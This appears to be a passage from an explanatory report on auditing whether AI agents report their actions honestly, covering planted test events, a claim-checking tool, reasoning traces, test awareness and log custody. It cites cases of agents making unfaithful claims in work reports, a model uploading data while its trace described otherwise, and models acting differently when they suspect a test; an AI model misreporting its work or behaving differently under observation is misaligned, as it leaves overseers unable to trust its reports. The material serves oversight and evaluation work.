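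The results can also be combined. In the storage example, a notice has to leave within 20 minutes, and the reader then has to make the right choice. If readers do equally well with all the timely notices, this agent's principal would respond correctly and in time to 270 × 0.8 = 216 of the 300 events, or 72%, which is lower than any single figure in the table.

### An audit of the storage agent

The auditor first lists the reportable events, because an auditor who wrote the list after seeing the evidence could excuse whatever the agent had missed. Zhao recommends fixing a claim's policy, scope, records, record-keepers and decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence. Here the claim might be that, in clean-up runs with a particular version of the model and harness, the agent names within 20 minutes every deleted volume that a service has used in the past 40 days.

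Next, the auditor sets up a test account with 2,400 dummy volumes and plants some reportable events. For example, one volume has had no logins for 90 days, so the clean-up rule selects it, but a payroll service still reads it once a month. As in the simulated training jobs, each planted volume should have a harmless twin, such as a volume whose service the company has shut down.

The auditor has to test the planted events too. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model reported each planted defect in their review jobs when it read only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. For the storage agent, the auditor should confirm that its tools can reveal the payroll service's visits. If they can't, a missing notice shows only that the agent couldn't see the problem.

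The agent then does the job under ordinary instructions, while the host logs deletions and the mail server logs notices. The clocks on the two machines must agree, or a late notice could appear to be on time. Someone plays the principal and replies after half an hour. If the agent asks about the payroll volume instead of deleting it, that is better than deleting it and reporting promptly, but the auditor counts it separately because there was no deletion to report.

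After the run, software matches notices to deletions by volume name and time, so a notice that doesn't name a volume can't be matched. A reportable deletion without a matching notice counts as a miss, and a notice about a deletion that never happened counts as a false claim.

Finally, the auditor gives the notices to people who know the company's systems but not the test. They have five minutes to decide whether to restore the volume, leave it deleted or stop the run. Some notices should concern harmless deletions, because otherwise someone who always chose to restore would get a perfect score. A second group also gets the full record. If both groups choose badly, better wording alone probably won't solve the problem.

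### How many events to plant

If the agent misses a share *m* of reportable events, its chance of reporting *n* independent events without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *m* is below 1%, the auditor needs enough events that an agent with a miss rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The auditor therefore needs 299 events with no misses. If the agent misses one, the number rises to 473. A small test proves much less, since an agent that reports 20 events out of 20 could still have a miss rate of almost 14%.

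The calculation assumes that the events are independent, which events in the same run usually aren't. An agent that decides early on to save everything for its final work report will be late with every event in that run. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between events. Ten events in one run with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.6 independent ones. At ten events per run, the auditor would need about 84 runs instead of 30.

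A perfect result also covers only the kind of event and the version of the agent that the auditor tested.

### Checking claims automatically

Matching deletions to notices is easy to automate, but checking everything else an agent claims is harder. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check such claims. It receives a complete work report and the conversation, commands and results that came before it. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the record, and returns a verdict with its reasons and the relevant excerpts. Its instructions draw on the types of error they had found in real reports, such as passing off a partial check as proof that something works. It doesn't receive anything from after the report, such as a user's complaint.

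Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had labelled by hand. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material but only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

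The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, which average 93.06%. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because about 79% of the claims were faithful, so a detector that labelled every claim faithful would be about 79% accurate. Its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

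The percentages imply that FaithDetector caught 421 of 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms. In one false alarm, an agent had reported that an installation created a file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

FaithDetector checks only what a report claims, so it can't find a deletion that the report leaves out. It also relies on the record it receives, which an unreliable harness may have written. Yang and colleagues excluded claims that the records couldn't settle. They haven't tested whether the tool helps people make better decisions, and they recommend it as an aid to human review, not a replacement.

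### What did the agent judge to be true?

An execution record can prove that a report was false, but it usually can't prove that the agent knew the report was false. Xiao and colleagues call this the central difficulty in testing for honesty, because an honesty bug is a conflict between a claim and the agent's own judgement.

An honest agent's report can be false because the software around it gave it false information. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it. An agent that then reports success is being honest, so training it to be more honest wouldn't help. A log of the messages to and from the model contained only the false result, but a separate log of the programs that ran exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

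Xiao and colleagues consider two kinds of evidence about an agent's judgement. One is the reasoning trace, which is direct evidence because the model writes it during the job. If the trace contradicts the report, and the agent didn't change its mind in between, the contradiction is good evidence of dishonesty. But the auditor needs the original trace, and some companies provide only a summary or nothing.

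A trace without such a conflict proves much less. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data to an outside service while its trace described answering without tools. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine openly available models and found that they had often settled on an answer before their traces reached it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a finding by Guan and colleagues that most current frontier models can be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly, through their traces.

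An auditor can ask any model follow-up questions, including one whose trace is secret, and can ask the same thing in several ways. The answers are indirect evidence, because the agent gives them after the event and may have changed its mind or taken the question as a hint that something was wrong. An agent that admits in an interview that a backup was damaged may not have realised this when it wrote its report.

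When a trace and a follow-up answer conflict about what the agent judged, the auditor should usually give the trace more weight, because it was recorded when the agent made the judgment. If neither is clear, the auditor should record the verdict on honesty as "inconclusive", which does not count as a pass. The auditor can still calculate all five measures because they don't depend on whether the agent was honest. A principal who acts on a false deadline loses the data whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

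### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may report more carefully than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it may instead be more careless, because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some situations may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to handle safely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In the other, on openly available models, doing so had little effect on their answers.

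*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Neutral instructions and realistic data reduce the risk that a model will recognise a test, but an auditor can't rule this out by searching the traces, because the model may not write down that it has recognised one.

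A better safeguard is to measure the agent's reporting in real work too. The host logs real deletions as well as planted ones, so the auditor can take a random sample of ordinary runs and count how many reportable deletions the agent reported in time. If the agent reported 95% in the test and 80% in real work, either it behaves differently when tested or the planted events were too easy. Either way, the principal should rely on the 80% figure.

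### When the judge is another model

Auditors will often use a language model to read thousands of notices, and these models overestimate how much supporting evidence they have found. Dai and colleagues asked three models to label each passage they cited as either the agent's own words or support for those words. The models overstated the share that was support by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

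Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because they make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent votes. The formula for correlated events also implies that judges with a correlation of 0.5 are never worth more than two independent judges, however many are added.

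Giving the judge less to decide is safer. Smyth and colleagues used software to work out which files an agent had opened, then gave their judge that list and the agent's report, so the judge had to decide only what the report claimed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends saving the judge's input, instructions and decision as well, so that a person can check them. That person should also sample claims the judge accepted, because any unfaithful claims it missed will be among them. With FaithDetector's error rates, 100 accepted claims would contain about three unfaithful ones.

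### Privacy, cost and who holds the records

A full record of an agent's work may contain customers' emails, passwords and business secrets, so keeping it creates a new risk. Much of an audit doesn't require that material. For example, to check which deletions the agent reported and how quickly, an auditor needs volume names, times and a note of which services used each volume, but not the data inside. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving different people different views of the record, so that someone affected by an action sees only the part that involves them. The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of every entry and can reveal one entry without revealing the others, though it doesn't guarantee that every action is logged.

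Storage is a modest burden. The outside log that Dai and colleagues kept had to be about as large as the records it checked, and their way of storing it made it 2.8 times as large. The time people spend reading is a bigger burden. One reader spending five minutes on each of 300 notices would need 25 hours. A company could test readers on a sample of the notices and have software check the rest.

The people who run the agent shouldn't be the only ones who hold the record, because they may want to hide its mistakes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to existing US security standards that call for separating duties and protecting audit logs from unauthorised changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has developers build the logging and deployers configure and protect it. Neither arrangement stops a deployer from rewriting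 its own log. The model's supplier can provide a check if it keeps its own copies of the messages. Dai and colleagues retrieved one supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly.

A supplier has its own interests to protect when its model is at fault, so it shouldn't be the sole record-keeper either. The deployer can keep the full log and regularly send an outside party a short code calculated from it. The code reveals none of the contents, but if anyone later changed the log, it would no longer match the code.

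The law doesn't yet settle these questions. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Many office and coding agents also may not count as high-risk.

A small company like PocketOS can do some checking without an auditor. It can have its host copy every deletion record to an account the agent's access tokens can't open. Once a month, someone who doesn't run the agent can compare a few of those records with the notices the company received.
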